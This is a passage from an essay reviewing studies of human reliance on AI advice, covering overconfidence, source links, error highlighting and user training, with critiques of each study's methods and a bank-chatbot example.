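Users should sometimes follow a chatbot even on its weakest subject. If a bank's chatbot gets 60% of questions about interest right and a customer working alone would get 40% right, the customer should follow it unless they can check the answer. A customer who overrates their own arithmetic will reject too many of the chatbot's answers, even if their mental model of the chatbot is perfectly accurate.

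He and colleagues looked for this effect among 249 people who answered difficult logic questions, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly with the AI's help. The researchers then divided them into three groups, with these average results:

| Measure | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
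|--|--|--|--|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer much less often and missed most of the chances to correct their mistakes. He et al. conclude that overestimating one's own competence causes under-reliance.

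The method could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts the AI's good advice and gets five right, while the other rejects it and gets two right. The first counts as having underestimated their score and the second as having overestimated it, though they were equally confident. So poor reliance may have put people in the "overestimated" group, rather than overconfidence causing poor reliance. Measuring confidence before anyone saw the AI's advice would avoid this problem.

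About half of the participants then took a short tutorial that gave the correct answers to four more questions and explained any mistakes they had made. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial also gave people evidence of its limits. On the next six questions, accuracy went from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their scores and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated them. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI.

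Luck is a simpler explanation. Someone who usually gets three or four out of six right will occasionally get five, and then count as having underestimated their score. That person will probably do worse on the next six questions, with or without a tutorial, while people who had an unlucky first round will tend to improve. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had taken the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the final questions.

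The study still shows how much accuracy people can lose by failing to combine their own judgement with a system's. Participants answered 57% of all the questions correctly with the AI's help, but would have answered 67% correctly by following it every time.

### Affording a check

A user who can check an answer doesn't need to decide whose judgement is better. Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources, which are one way to check, improve people's decisions. Theta's responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links. The table shows how often participants answered correctly. The last column is the average of the other two because Theta was right half of the time.

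| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall |
|--|--|--|--|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources alone led people to follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

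The best choice depends on how accurate the system is. Sources alone led to the most correct answers here, but only because Theta was wrong so often. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources would help if the system were right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of answers right with both, and 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. They also spent about 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't click.

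Leaving the links unopened was reasonable in this experiment, because checking took a minute and participants received the same $3.75 even if they answered wrongly. A bank customer deciding whether to repay a loan early has much more to lose and would probably check more often. People also click more when someone is watching. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while explaining their thoughts to the researchers, and they clicked on sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

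Han and colleagues' translation study shows that people can also check too much. For help, some participants saw a written transcript of the French audio, and others saw highlights on parts of the translation that probably contained errors.

| Help | Program's answers correct | Average final score |
|--|--|--|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

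The highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because retranslating a sentence reduced the score and people often retranslated any sentence that was highlighted, even if its error didn't affect the question. Counting only correct answers would have made the highlights look like a success. With 15 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The clearest benefit was for people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 without help, but that comparison involved only 11 people.

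Highlights show people where to look but not whether checking is worth the effort. Similarly, a bank could mark every figure in its chatbot's replies as "please verify". Customers who did so would make fewer mistakes but waste time checking figures that were almost certainly right, and many would soon start ignoring the message.

### Acting on what one knows

People can understand a system better and still use it less carefully. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people read about either what an AI writing assistant does or how it works, then used it to write a cover letter. The assistant occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People who had read how it works showed a better understanding of it and rated it as more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

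This study comes closer to a full test than most of the others, because the researchers varied what people knew, measured their understanding and counted the errors they let through. The result contradicts the simple claim that any improvement in a mental model leads to better reliance. It is weaker evidence about knowledge of scope. Learning how an assistant produces text doesn't give users a reason to expect bad grammar, and may even lead them to expect good grammar, since language models usually write grammatically. A description that warned of grammatical errors might have had a different effect.

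Knowing why a system fails can also make its failures seem less worrying. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make errors distrusted it, even when it was reliable. If they learned why it might err, they trusted it and relied on it more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

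Explaining why a system makes errors can correct under-reliance on a good system, but it can also encourage over-reliance on a bad one. The explanation makes errors easier to forgive without necessarily helping the user identify the next one. A bank might warn customers that its chatbot sometimes gets interest wrong "because repayment histories are complicated". Customers may find this reassuring and follow the chatbot's advice more often.

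General training in using AI carries a similar risk. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts. One task was a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4's competence. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it correctly, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had also taken the course.

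The training therefore did not protect consultants on tasks the system couldn't do, and may have made things worse. But a course on writing prompts teaches people to get more out of a system, not to recognise problems it will get wrong. People who have just learned to use a tool well may trust its output more, including on tasks it can't do.

More specific training seems to work better. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people attended a brief session on how a model's performance can vary across kinds of data. Afterwards, they relied less on the model when it was wrong about data unlike its training examples, though they may also have started rejecting more correct answers. This training is much closer to teaching scope than a course on prompts or an explanation of how the system works.

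Even good training may have a small effect, because people can fail to use it at several points. Suppose that 40% of the bank's customers would follow a wrong answer about interest, and the bank teaches all its customers that the chatbot is weak on this subject. Of those who would have followed the answer, three-quarters recognise that their question is about interest, half of that group have a practical way to check the answer, and half of those who can check do so. The training then prevents 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19%, of the mistakes, and the share of customers who follow the wrong answer falls from 40% to 32.5%.

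A study with one such decision per person would need about 640 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most experiments on mental models and reliance are far smaller, though some gain precision by asking each person many questions. When a small experiment finds no benefit, the lesson may have failed, or it may have worked about as well as anyone could expect. Researchers could tell these apart by measuring separately whether people remember the weakness, notice that a question falls under it, and check the answer when doing so takes little effort.
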